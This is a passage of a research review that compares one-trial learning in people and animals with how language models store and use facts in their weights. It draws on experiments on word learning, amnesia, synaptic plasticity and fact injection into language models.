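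Seven to ten days later, a research assistant showed the children nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 chose olive, but so did six of 20 other children who had never heard the word, presumably because olive looked like the odd one out. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

Other tests gave some signs of learning. One child called olive "crum". Of the eight children who understood a question about which words name colours, four accepted "chromium" as a colour and rejected a made-up word. Carey and Bartlett concluded that about half the children had learned something from one hearing, though often only that "chromium" names a colour or that olive has its own name. After two more hearings ten weeks later, only one child had learned the word fully.

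Later experiments mostly used a simpler task. A child sees two familiar objects and a new one, hears a request for "the cheem", and usually picks the new object. She can reason her way to this choice by ruling out the objects whose names she knows. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, tested whether children remembered the new names. The two-year-olds were excellent at choosing the right object, but five minutes later they remembered very few of the names.

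Older children can remember a new word for longer when they have fewer to learn. *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011) cites a 1997 experiment by Lori Markson and Paul Bloom in which people remembered a single new word a month later. Horst and Samuelson's children were younger and met eight new names in one session. A three-year-old may therefore remember one word for weeks, even though a two-year-old forgets most of a group of new words within minutes.

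People may also keep only selected information from an encounter with a word. In the experiments in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, learners guessed one meaning and kept it until something contradicted it. They didn't retain the other possible meanings or the details of the earlier situations. If the first guess is wrong, the learner remembers little that could help with the next one, unlike a scrub jay, which keeps a detailed record of a cache.

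### Facts and skills

Memory for connected facts falls between memory for pictures and memory for syllables. The healthy volunteers in Squire's study, who were 73 on average, also took a standard test in which people hear two short stories once. Half an hour later, they recalled 28.5 of the 50 pieces of information. Younger adults would probably recall more, but few people would recall everything.

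Most forgetting happens early. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, then measured how much less work it took to relearn them. The saving was 44 per cent after an hour, 34 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after a month. He had repeated every list many times, so a single reading would have left him with less. People forget meaningful facts more slowly than nonsense syllables.

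Recalling a fact slows its loss. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled slightly more than the others, 81 per cent against 75, but after a week they recalled less, 42 per cent against 56. In everyday life, people have often practised recalling the facts they seem to have learned in one trial. If Ana tells her partner about the odd lift on Monday evening, she has had a second trial before the courier arrives.

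One trial is rarely enough to learn a skill. Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million answers from students using practice software for mathematics, science and languages. A typical student got about 65 per cent right after the initial lesson, and needed about seven attempts at each piece of knowledge to reach 80 per cent. Perceptual skills can take longer. In *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning* (2024), people needed about 100 trials before they were measurably better at the patterns they had practised than at new ones. Motor skills can improve for years. A 1959 study found that workers making cigars on a machine kept getting faster for about two years.

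Learning can also be slow when a subject is new. Carey and Bartlett describe work by Mabel Rice with 11 children who knew no colour words. They needed 85 trials on average to learn to call red objects "red", and another 52 for "green". Four of them still couldn't tell the two words apart after 1,000 trials, and the others needed 430. Yet in Carey and Bartlett's own experiment, children who knew only one or two colour words learned about "chromium" as readily as those who knew nine or more. A little prior knowledge seems to reduce the number of trials needed from hundreds to a few.

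The same applies to Patel's saxophone lesson, because no person learns the instrument from one attempt either. A human student's advantage is continual learning rather than one-trial learning, since every attempt changes the player a little and the changes add up over months.

### The five abilities in people

**Storing it at once** has the best support of the five abilities. Standing showed six people 1,000 striking pictures, and they scored 99.6 per cent on a recognition test right afterwards. But his other experiment suggests they would have recalled far fewer.

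How long people remember something after a single trial depends on the material. They recognise most pictures for at least two or three days, and seeing a clear picture once can help them identify a degraded version of it five months later. They forget many details of a story within half an hour. People can remember a single new word for a month, but a two-year-old taught several new words may forget them within five minutes.

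People are also good at retaining old knowledge while learning new things. Standing's students recognised photographs from the first day as well as those from the fifth, although they had seen 8,000 others in between. He suspected that fatigue had made the later pictures harder to remember, which may have masked some forgetting of the earlier ones. Interference is stronger when new facts share a cue with old ones, as in the word-pair experiments, but even there the loss was partial.

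The evidence is thinner for **generalising from one example** after a delay, which Xu and Tenenbaum did not test. It is thinnest for **using what was learned in a new way**. People can describe a remembered photograph in words, and they can use a clear picture to make sense of a degraded one. But none of these experiments measured how often real people can, like Ana, learn a fact once and use it a day later to solve a problem that nobody mentioned when they learned it.

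A fair comparison between people and a machine has to use the same material, test and delay. A current language model with a short story in its context can easily recall more than 28 of 50 details half an hour later. People do better the next day if the model has kept no notes. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI remembers an address from earlier in the day. The human standard for that question should be the share of adults who still know the address after hearing it once, which is unlikely to be 100 per cent.

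## Whether the brain uses a separate system for one-trial learning

According to complementary learning systems theory, most of people's one-trial learning depends on the hippocampus. If so, someone without a hippocampus should still learn from repetition, but hardly at all from single experiences. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and the tissue around it from both sides of a 27-year-old man's brain to treat his epilepsy. Psychologists studied the man, Henry Molaison, as patient H.M. for the next half-century.

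### What people can learn without a working hippocampus

Two years after the operation, H.M. scored 112 on an intelligence test, a little above the average of 100. He could keep a number in mind for as long as he repeated it, but lost it once something distracted him, and he forgot new people within minutes of meeting them. But Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that he could still learn a skill, tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer errors on each of three days, although he never remembered having tried it before.

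H.M. learned new facts very slowly, if at all. He failed to learn the meanings of a few uncommon words even after long drill. But he could draw a floor plan of the house he moved into five years after the operation, having walked through it every day for years. In 2004 Brian Skotko and colleagues gave him the same crossword puzzles day after day. He learned some answers when the clue linked new information to something he had known before 1953, such as the Salk vaccine to polio, but not answers that were entirely new to him.

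Peter Bayley and Larry Squire measured the effect of repetition in another patient, E.P., whose amnesia was even more severe. They taught him three-word sentences such as "venom caused fever" in 24 sessions over 12 weeks. He slowly got better at completing "venom caused", though he stayed far behind healthy people. He was no more confident of his right answers than of his wrong ones. When the researchers changed the cue to "venom induced", he failed altogether.

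This is roughly what the theory predicts for a slow learner working alone. The failure with "induced" shows that E.P. had acquired a habit of finishing a particular phrase, which is much less useful than knowing a fact. If Ana had learned about the tarn this way, she might have been able to complete her colleague's sentence after three months, but she still couldn't have helped the courier.

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who fit the theory less well. Each had suffered damage to the hippocampus, one at birth, one at age four and one at age nine, and scans showed that it was about half the normal size. None could reliably find their way around, remember an appointment or say what they had done that day. Yet all three had gone to ordinary schools and learned to read and write, and their vocabulary and general knowledge were in or near the normal range.

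The case supports the two-system view because it shows that people can have good general knowledge despite poor memory for events. But if the hippocampus has to store each experience and replay it to the neocortex, these children should have had great trouble learning thousands of words and facts. Perhaps they didn't need replay, because school and everyday life repeat most words and facts many times, mixed with others. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues suggested that the cortex next to the hippocampus, which H.M. had largely lost and these three had kept, can acquire facts by itself. Squire and Stuart Zola replied that the three may have had enough memory for events left to learn in the usual way. In a later experiment, one of the three, Jon, learned new facts more slowly than the comparison group, so the hippocampus does seem to affect speed.

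These patients also bear on the argument's first premise, that general intelligence needs online learning from one or a few trials. H.M. and Jon both did well on intelligence tests despite very poor memory for single experiences. So if intelligence means reasoning and general knowledge, a person can evidently have it without much one-trial learning of facts. The premise seems much more plausible if intelligence means managing a job or a household, because all of these patients needed help with everyday life.

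### The dispute over fast mapping in amnesia

In 2011 Tali Sharon, Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa reported a result that would have changed this account. They showed amnesic patients a picture of an unfamiliar animal, such as a numbat, next to a familiar one, and asked a question such as whether the numbat's tail pointed up. The patients could identify the numbat by ruling out the animal they knew, much as children do when they hear a new word. Patients with damage to the hippocampus later matched names to pictures about as well as healthy people, even after a week. They failed when the researchers simply told them to remember the names. Sharon and colleagues concluded that the neocortex can learn an arbitrary name quickly if the learner has to infer what it refers to.

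Other groups couldn't reproduce this. In 2014 Christine Smith, Squire and colleagues found no such benefit in their patients. David Warren and Melissa Duff found that patients could pick the right object during the task but didn't retain its name. Andrea Greve, Elisa Cooper and Richard Henson found no benefit in healthy older people, who ought to benefit too because their hippocampus has usually shrunk somewhat. In a 2019 review, the same three researchers found little evidence that this kind of learning gives adults any special advantage.

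All the patient groups were small, and no two patients have the same damage, so the original patients may have had some intact tissue that the later ones lacked. Still, one positive result against several failures is weak evidence that the neocortex can store arbitrary names in a trial or two.

### How a cell in the hippocampus changes in one pass

Studies of amnesia show which parts of the brain must be intact, but not how a connection between neurons could change enough in a single trial. The traditional theory, proposed by Donald Hebb in 1949, is that a connection gets stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. In most laboratory versions of this rule, the two neurons must fire within tens of milliseconds of each other, usually dozens of times. Madar, Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, point out that such a rule is too weak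 for learning from one or a few trials, and that its time window is too short to link events seconds apart.

Jeffrey Magee's laboratory found a faster mechanism by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026). His team was recording from the hippocampus of running rodents to study dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. Some hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire only when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. The team noticed that a silent cell could acquire a place field after a single plateau potential, a surge of voltage in the dendrites that lasts up to several hundred milliseconds.

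In its 2017 experiments, the team followed 27 cells that had been silent for at least the first five minutes. In seven of them, plateaus arose naturally, and the cell had a place field after an average of 1.4 laps with a plateau. In the other 20, the experimenters triggered the plateaus with an electric current, on about five laps per cell. So the best evidence for learning in a single pass comes from a small number of cells. Madar and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably one artificial pulse triggers a plateau, because experimenters usually repeat the pulse about five times.

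The plateau strengthened inputs that had been active up to several seconds before or after it. The team tested this using the mice's running speed. A mouse moving at 20 centimetres a second covers 60 centimetres in three seconds, but only 4 millimetres in 20 milliseconds. A faster mouse should therefore get a wider place field if the window lasts seconds, because it passes through more places in that time, but speed should make almost no difference if the window lasts milliseconds. The fields did get wider with speed, consistent with a window of seconds. On later laps, speed no longer affected the width of the field, so it had affected how the cell learned rather than how it fired.

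Magee named this mechanism behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. The leading explanation is that an active input leaves its synapse with a chemical tag that fades over a few seconds. The plateau sends a signal through the whole dendrite, which changes only the synapses that still carry a tag.

Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, found that the change also depends on how strong the synapse already is. A simplified version of the rule is

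$$\Delta w_i = g_i\,(w_i^{*} - w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the strength of synapse $i$, and $g_i$ runs from 0, for an input outside the window, to 1. The target strength $w_i^{*}$ is high for inputs active close to the plateau and low for inputs active a few seconds before or after it. Suppose a cell has its place field at 120 centimetres along a circular track, and a plateau then occurs at 10 centimetres. The input for 120 centimetres has a strength of 3 and a target of 1, and the input for 10 centimetres has a strength of 1 and a target of 3. If $g$ is 1 for both, one plateau swaps their strengths, and the place field moves to 10 centimetres.

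A gradient step for a single unit also uses one signal, the unit's error, for all its weights. But as far as anyone knows, the plateau doesn't measure the error in the cell's output.

| | Hebbian rule (spike timing) | Behavioural timescale plasticity | Gradient step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a change | Both neurons fire | A plateau in the receiving neuron | An error in the network's output |
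| Time window | Tens of milliseconds | Several seconds | None, since the program has the input and the error together |
| Size of one change | Very small | Large | Set by the learning rate, usually very small |
| What sets the direction | Which neuron fires first | Timing and the present strength of the synapse | Whatever reduces the error |

The brain can therefore store information in its connections in a single trial. This weakens the case that one-trial learning must use something other than connection strengths, although it doesn't answer Gallistel's question about how a brain reads a number back. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* shows that a network with a rule of this kind can store a memory in one trial and retrieve it from part of its content, even if each synapse has only two possible strengths. In that model, the signal that permits a change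 arrives more or less at random, whatever the receiving cell is doing, so the network doesn't calculate which cells should store an experience.

The mechanism stores information quickly but does not protect what a cell stored before. Milstein and colleagues triggered plateaus in 24 cells that already had place fields. In most of them, the field moved towards the new location and the inputs that had supported the old field weakened. An animal's memory of a place presumably involves many cells, so it could survive changes in a few of them. But if the brain keeps its old memories intact, it must do so by how it selects the cells or synapses to change, rather than by changing them only slightly.

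There are also doubts about how widely the mechanism applies. Daniel Dombeck, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, told Quanta Magazine that researchers have seen it only in limited circumstances, mainly when animals learn locations, and his laboratory finds it in some hippocampal cells but not all. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* extends the evidence to responses unrelated to location. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* still lists as an open question whether the mechanism operates beyond the part of the hippocampus where Magee's team found it. Anant Jain, who studies its chemistry, isn't convinced that it departs from Hebb's theory, since Hebb never specified a timescale of milliseconds. Most of this work measures when a cell fires, so its connection to what an animal remembers about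 a single event is plausible but mostly inferred.

### One-trial learning in other parts of the brain

Rats that feel sick hours after drinking something with a new flavour will avoid that flavour from then on, often after a single experience. This taste aversion depends on the brainstem, the amygdala and the part of the cortex that handles taste. Damage to the hippocampus mostly leaves it intact. People also learn taste aversions this way. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that causes nausea. Weeks later, about a fifth of them chose it over another activity or flavour, compared with roughly 70 per cent of children in the comparison groups.

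Animals learn taste aversions quickly because evolution has predisposed them to link sickness with taste. Rats, for example, readily associate sickness with a taste but not with a light or a sound. The learning is also rigid. People who know that a drug, rather than the food, made them ill can still find the food disgusting. So a system can store something after one trial and keep it without being able to use it in new ways.

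Squire's experiment with degraded photographs found another exception. His patients with severe memory loss also got better at naming the degraded images after seeing the originals once, although they had little conscious memory of seeing them. The cerebellum, where Purkinje cells learn when to trigger a blink, may be a further exception, though the evidence that it stores memories after one trial is thin.

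A recent exception is harder to dismiss as a special case. In *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026) put a mouse in an arena with a loose piece of tape, sticky side up. The mouse would touch the tape, get stuck and pull itself free. At least a day later, they put the mouse back with a new piece of tape somewhere else. Of 56 mice, 71 per cent touched the tape within 15 seconds the first time, but only 29 per cent did the second time. Tape that wasn't sticky had no such effect. Contact of less than five seconds was enough for most mice to learn, and other groups still avoided the tape a month later, even after training on three other tasks in between.

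Piette and colleagues traced this to the striatum, a deep brain structure usually associated with habits and slowly acquired skills. Brief contact strengthened connections from the cortex to the striatum through a process that uses the brain's own cannabis-like molecules. When the researchers removed the receptor for these molecules from the cortical neurons of some mice, 18 per cent of them avoided the tape after brief contact, compared with 63 per cent of normal mice. After long contact, both groups learned about equally well, so another mechanism must have taken over.

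The groups were small (11 and 16 mice for brief contact), and the hippocampus may well contribute to remembering the arena. Avoidance was also far from complete, since 91 per cent of the mice in the main experiment touched the tape again in the second session. But the result goes against a simple division in which the hippocampus learns fast and everything else learns slowly, because one region seems to have both a fast and a slow process at the same connections.

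### Rats that already know where things are

The two-system theory says that the neocortex has to learn slowly, so fast learning there would be the most serious problem for the theory. Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues seemed to have found it in 2007. They trained rats for several weeks on six pairs of flavours and places. A rat tasted banana, for example, in a start box, then entered an arena where it could dig up more banana at one particular sand well out of six.

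Once the rats knew all six pairs, the experimenters replaced two of the pairs with new flavours at new wells. A single trial with each new pair was enough for the rats to remember it the next day. The experimenters then destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. Doing this three hours after the trial erased the new memories, but doing it after 48 hours did not. Rats usually depend on the hippocampus for several weeks after this kind of learning. Another group of rats trained in an arena where the pairs kept changing, so they never built up a stable map, and they did not learn new pairs from a single trial.

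James McClelland, one of the theory's originators, responded in 2013 using the network that had learned about penguins. After the usual training on plants and animals, he taught it about a cardinal, a bird that behaves like the other birds it knew. The network learned this quickly, with little damage to its other knowledge. It again took longer to learn about the penguin, which can swim but not fly, and doing so interfered more with what it already knew. The learning rate was the same in both cases.

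The difference arises because, in a network with several layers, the change a gradient step makes to one weight is multiplied by other weights. The change therefore has a bigger effect where earlier training has built strong connections, as in the small network with output $a \times b$. McClelland's network already had strong connections from its representation of birds to flying and feathers, so it only had to link "cardinal" to that representation to learn that cardinals fly and have feathers.

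This explanation saves the theory by moving it closer to the view that prior knowledge makes one trial enough, but it still requires a fast memory. Rats that lost the hippocampus three hours after learning new pairs forgot them, and rats that had already lost it couldn't learn any more. Well-organised knowledge cut the time the rats needed the hippocampus from weeks to less than two days, but not to zero. The rats also couldn't have worked out where a new flavour would be from the old pairs. With six wells to choose from, a rat still had to learn up to 2.6 bits of information from the trial and store it.

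### How dendrites could protect overlapping memories

In the standard theory, the hippocampus avoids interference by using different cells for different experiences. The theoretical study *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (Sebastian Onasch, Christoph Miehl and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) explores whether the same cell could instead take part in several memories, using a different dendrite for each. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) describes this as a realistic proposal that still needs experimental confirmation.

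The model stores a memory as an assembly, a group of strongly interconnected neurons that become active together. Each neuron has several dendritic branches. Miehl (2025) explains that the balance between excitation and inhibition on a branch determines whether its synapses get stronger or weaker, and by how much. Inhibitory neurons signal the current context. They release one set of branches from inhibition so that those branches can learn, and they hold the others fixed. With 400 such neurons, the model learned overlapping assemblies without erasing earlier ones.

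The two-weight unit that lost its correct output for ordinary lifts shows why this can work. Suppose its original weights, (1, 0), are on one branch, and a second branch is open only in Ana's building. A full-sized correction for the east lift gives the second branch the weights (−0.64, −0.48). In Ana's building, the two branches together give 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for the east lift, which is right. Everywhere else the second branch is closed, and the output for an ordinary lift is still 1. But if Ana's building also has an ordinary lift, the second branch is open there too, and the output for that lift drops to 0.36. The protection therefore depends on how well the context signal separates cases that need the correction from cases that don't.

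Onasch and colleagues assume such a signal and don't explain how a brain would learn it. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from the research network to which one of the team belongs, describes a task in which the model had to distinguish things that looked the same, such as the letter O and a zero. By combining visual and auditory input, the model formed separate assemblies for the two meanings. It could also recall an assembly from part of the input. The mechanism would let one set of neurons learn new things without a second system to replay the old ones, at least where contexts are clearly different. But it deals with protecting memories and doesn't address how fast they form, so it isn't a model of one-trial learning.

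*Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Marcos, 2026) reports experiments that altered inhibition in the mouse dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that many researchers consider most important for pattern separation. Mice with less inhibition during learning were later better at telling similar experiences apart, but their memories suffered more interference. More inhibition made memories more stable, but the mice confused similar experiences. These results complicate the usual account of pattern separation, in which strong inhibition keeps few cells active and so reduces both confusion and interference. The hippocampus seems to adjust a trade-off between confusion and interference, as a designer does when choosing a network's learning rate.

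### From one evolved brain to machines in general

The brain is one evolved system that can learn from a single trial. We could conclude that a machine must do it the same way only if we knew that the reasons for the brain's design also apply to the machine.

Interference affects artificial networks too, but engineers can deal with it in ways that evolution couldn't. A company that runs a language model can save a copy of the model's connections before training it on something risky, keep a word-for-word transcript of the day, and train the model on 64 rewordings of a remark within minutes. A brain can't do any of these. The brain's division of labour may also partly result from its evolutionary history, since evolution modifies existing structures and can't start from scratch.

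Honeybees have no hippocampus, but they can learn to expect sugar from a smell after a single pairing and remember it for a day or more. They rely on structures called mushroom bodies, in which each smell activates only a small share of a very large number of cells. The hippocampus also uses sparse activity like this to keep experiences from interfering with each other. Because lineages that separated more than 500 million years ago both use it, sparse activity is probably a good general way to reduce interference, and a better candidate for copying into machines than the hippocampus as a whole.

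## Whether a network can use a fact or experience written into its weights

Weights can be an adequate memory without working like a brain, but they must retain facts learned in training, and the network must be able to use those facts. Researchers can test both by training a language model on invented facts, which can't have been in its earlier training data, and then asking about them without including them in its context.

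### How many exposures a fact needs

The best-known early estimate is about a thousand exposures per fact. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per weight if they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit if they saw it 100 times. Studies of natural text pointed to even slower learning. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests this may be because those studies counted mentions of a person or thing, and a text can mention Lincoln without giving his year of birth.

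The same paper planted invented facts in the training text of models with 360 million weights and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off after around 1,000. These models are very small, and research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025) found that larger ones memorise more of their training text and can do so after fewer repetitions.

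A model may learn a fact gradually, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how recall changes with the number of exposures instead of looking for a threshold. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which each exposure to a fictional fact slightly raised the probability the model assigned to it, and the gain faded unless the model was trained on the fact again. The timing of exposures should therefore matter as well as their number. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model with a billion weights recalled frequent facts better, but that frequency alone didn't determine which facts it learned and forgot.

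The most detailed recent measurements come from web search. In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce the address of the page a search query leads to. The query "nyt connections", for example, leads to a puzzle page at the New York Times. Each pairing of a query with a page is a small fact, and the team could count how often it appeared in training. A model with 4 billion weights ranked the right page first for 37 per cent of the pairs that appeared only once.

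One exposure can evidently leave something useful in the weights, but how much depends on what the model already knows. In another run, the model learned another name for a familiar page much more easily than it learned a new page. It got 44 per cent of single-exposure pairs right when the page belonged to an older set, in which a typical page had 98 different pairs in the training data, and 10 per cent right when the page belonged to a newer set, in which a typical page had two.

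Larger models also learn more from each exposure. A small model can make up for its size through repetition, but this has a downside. The table shows models trained on 32 million pages, with two queries for each page.

| Model | Exposures per pair | Right page first, trained queries | Right page first, new queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion weights | 2 | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 0.6 billion weights | 16 | 67.4% | 14.5% |
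| 14 billion weights | 2 | 64.3% | 22.1% |

After 16 exposures, the small model recalled its training queries slightly better than the large one did. But it got worse at new queries for the same pages, scoring hardly better than before any exposure to them (13.7 per cent). Varied wording avoids this. For pages with enough queries, Xu and colleagues compared eight exposures to each of two queries with one exposure to each of sixteen. Accuracy on new queries was 18.6 per cent with the repeated queries and 30.6 per cent with the varied ones.

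They also found that forgetting depends on how much the model learns afterwards. They measured this by adding up the learning rate over all the training steps after an exposure:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{t > t_0} \eta_t$$

Here $t_0$ is the step at which the model saw the pair, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. The model had half forgotten a pair by the time $\Lambda$ reached about 0.42, which takes 12,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.000035. Among pairs with the same amount of later training, adding more pages did no further harm, so the model was probably not running out of room. It had stored only about 0.66 bits per weight, a third of what Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored. A model must run out of room eventually, and a study summarised in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) found that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size.

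### Twenty facts written one after another

A model that learns on the job has to write each new fact into weights that earlier facts have already changed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this with twenty invented facts and Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when its temperature drops below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small adapter, merged it into the model's weights, and went on to the next. They then asked five types of question:

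| Type | Example | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | When does Zorvathine melt or freeze? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does it do in severe cold? | It melts |
| Application | How would you make a solid piece liquid? | Cool it |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, it would melt |
| Counterfactual | How does it differ from an ordinary metal when cooled? | It melts |

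They compared two kinds of training material. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other was a set of 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, gave a consequence of it in some situation, or contrasted it with the usual rule.

Strict grading required the conclusion that the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that merely stated the fact. Right after learning a single fact, models trained on repeated statements of it scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict. Such a model might say that Zorvathine melts in the cold but fail to conclude that the flask would melt. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results. Training on 24 different rewordings and recall questions,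 with no worked-out consequences, reduced the gap from 27 points to 5, so the varied examples didn't help merely by giving away the conclusions.

After all twenty facts, the researchers returned to the first nineteen, without the counterfactual questions. They also tried distillation, in which a copy of the model (the teacher) answers with the fact in its prompt, and the model learns to give the same answers without it.

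| Training for every fact | Strict accuracy on the first 19 facts |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on answers the model itself wrote | 27% or 31%, depending on the measure of error |
| Varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, the figures for repeated statements and varied examples were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

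The original model answered 91 per cent of questions correctly when it had the fact in its prompt, but that score is lenient. A closer comparison uses strict grading and only the application and composition questions. On these, the original model scored 83 per cent with new facts in its prompt, while the model that had learned from varied examples scored about 46 per cent on earlier facts in its weights. The context therefore still worked much better as a memory than the weights did.

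### Why later facts decide what survives

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a fact lasts longer when the model has learned it well. They wrote one fact, then ten more, and varied the training material for the first fact and the later ten separately. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact at the end, averaged over 24 facts.

| Original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
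| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The training material for the original fact made no clear difference. The material for the later facts made a difference of almost 38 points.

The model's wrong answers suggest a reason. After the twentieth write, the model failed every question about some of the facts it had learned from repeated statements. In 225 of its 327 wrong answers about those facts, it gave content from a fact it had learned later. Training repeatedly on one sentence seems to make a model produce that sentence in reply to questions about other things. Varied examples need different answers, so the model has to learn when the new fact is relevant. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. O'Neill and colleagues mention another, that 24 steps on one sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples,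 and larger changes do more damage.

They also trained each new adapter to use different directions in the weights from the earlier ones. This barely helped (46.7 per cent, against 44.4 without it), but the overlap was already below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method had little interference from overlap to remove.

The model hadn't completely erased the facts it could no longer use. The researchers tracked the probability $p$ that it gave to a standard sentence stating each fact:

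$$\text{trace} = \frac{\log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}{\log p_{\text{written}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}$$

The trace is 0 before training on the fact and 1 immediately afterwards. In the 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the median trace was still 0.69.

This is less than it sounds, because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose training raised the probability of an answer from one in a million to 60 per cent. If 69 per cent of the rise survived on this scale, the probability would be about 1 per cent. That is almost ten thousand times the original probability, but the model would nearly always give a different answer. A remaining increase like this shows that the weights retain some information about the fact, but not that anyone could get the model to use it again.

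Some of the loss may also come from general damage to the model. After training on twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of unrelated tasks fell from 81 to 62 per cent. It could still use the twenty facts fairly well when the researchers put them back into its prompt (77 per cent), so it had lost access to the facts more than the ability to reason with them.

### Latent learning and the reversal curse

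O'Neill and colleagues chose training examples for facts they knew they would ask about, but people often learn things that have no use at the time. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett reported that rats could learn their way around a maze before it contained any food. In later experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water without taking any, but went straight to the right place once they needed either. Psychologists call this latent learning. Lampinen and colleagues argue that deep networks mostly can't do it with their weights.

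The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained language models on sentences about invented celebrities, including one that said Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that, given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. A model with this problem could learn that a tarn is the grey tag from reception and still be unable to say what the grey tag from reception is called. It can answer if the sentence is in its context.

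The curse depends partly on how a model trains. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text, got about 80 per cent of reversed questions right, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, got none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training on text in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. So weights can support reversed questions. But training in both directions prepares a model for one particular new use, and Lampinen and colleagues wanted to know about new uses in general. They trained networks from scratch on tests that included the following three:

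- **Codebooks.** Each of 4,096 codebooks gave a code for every one of 40 symbols. The network saw the full list for each codebook and practised writing messages in code, but for some codebooks the practice messages never used certain symbols. The test was to encode messages made up of those symbols, without the list in the context.
- **Reversals.** The network learned 20,000 statements about 1,000 things, such as that X contains Y. It also learned nearly all of them in reverse (Y is part of X). The test was on 200 reversed statements that it had not seen.
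- **Mazes.** An agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze. It often passed the other five on the way, but never had to go to them. The test was to find those five.

The codebook test shows the problem most clearly, because the network could do each step of the task separately. It could recite the list for a codebook, including the symbols it had never used, and it could encode those symbols correctly if the list was in its context. But when it had to rely on its weights for the list, its accuracy on those symbols was close to zero, as it was on the unseen reversals.

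The researchers then put the relevant training example in a second network's context, usually along with irrelevant ones. This solved the codebook and reversal tests almost completely. It also made the agents in the mazes significantly better at finding the five objects, though they were still far worse at finding these than the objects they had practised on. Planning a long route from a remembered one is harder than looking up a single fact. Retrieving only irrelevant examples didn't help much, so the benefit came from the content of the memory, not just from having more text to read.

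This is good evidence for what a separate memory of experiences could add. However, the networks had an "oracle", meaning that the experimenters chose the relevant example for them, as if somebody handed Ana the note about the lift whenever a courier arrived. A real system would have to find the relevant example itself, a problem Lampinen and colleagues deliberately left aside.

To learn to use their context, the networks also needed training examples that contained both a fact and a question that depended on it. Without such examples, accuracy with the oracle was only about 12 per cent on unseen reversals and 6 per cent on unused codebook symbols.

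The network without retrieval did better when it could infer the answer from related facts. In a fourth test, about categories and their properties, it did fairly well if most similar things shared the property in question. For example, if all the other birds in its training data have wings, it can infer that eagles do too. When the researchers removed such clues, performance fell and retrieval became more useful, though the benefit remained small.

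### Eight update methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two change only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE keeps a file of lessons. Four change the weights: ordinary training, self-distillation (SDFT), and two kinds of reinforcement learning (GRPO and SDPO). The other two are Cartridges, which compresses documents into stored keys and values, and In-Place TTT, which uses temporary fast weights.

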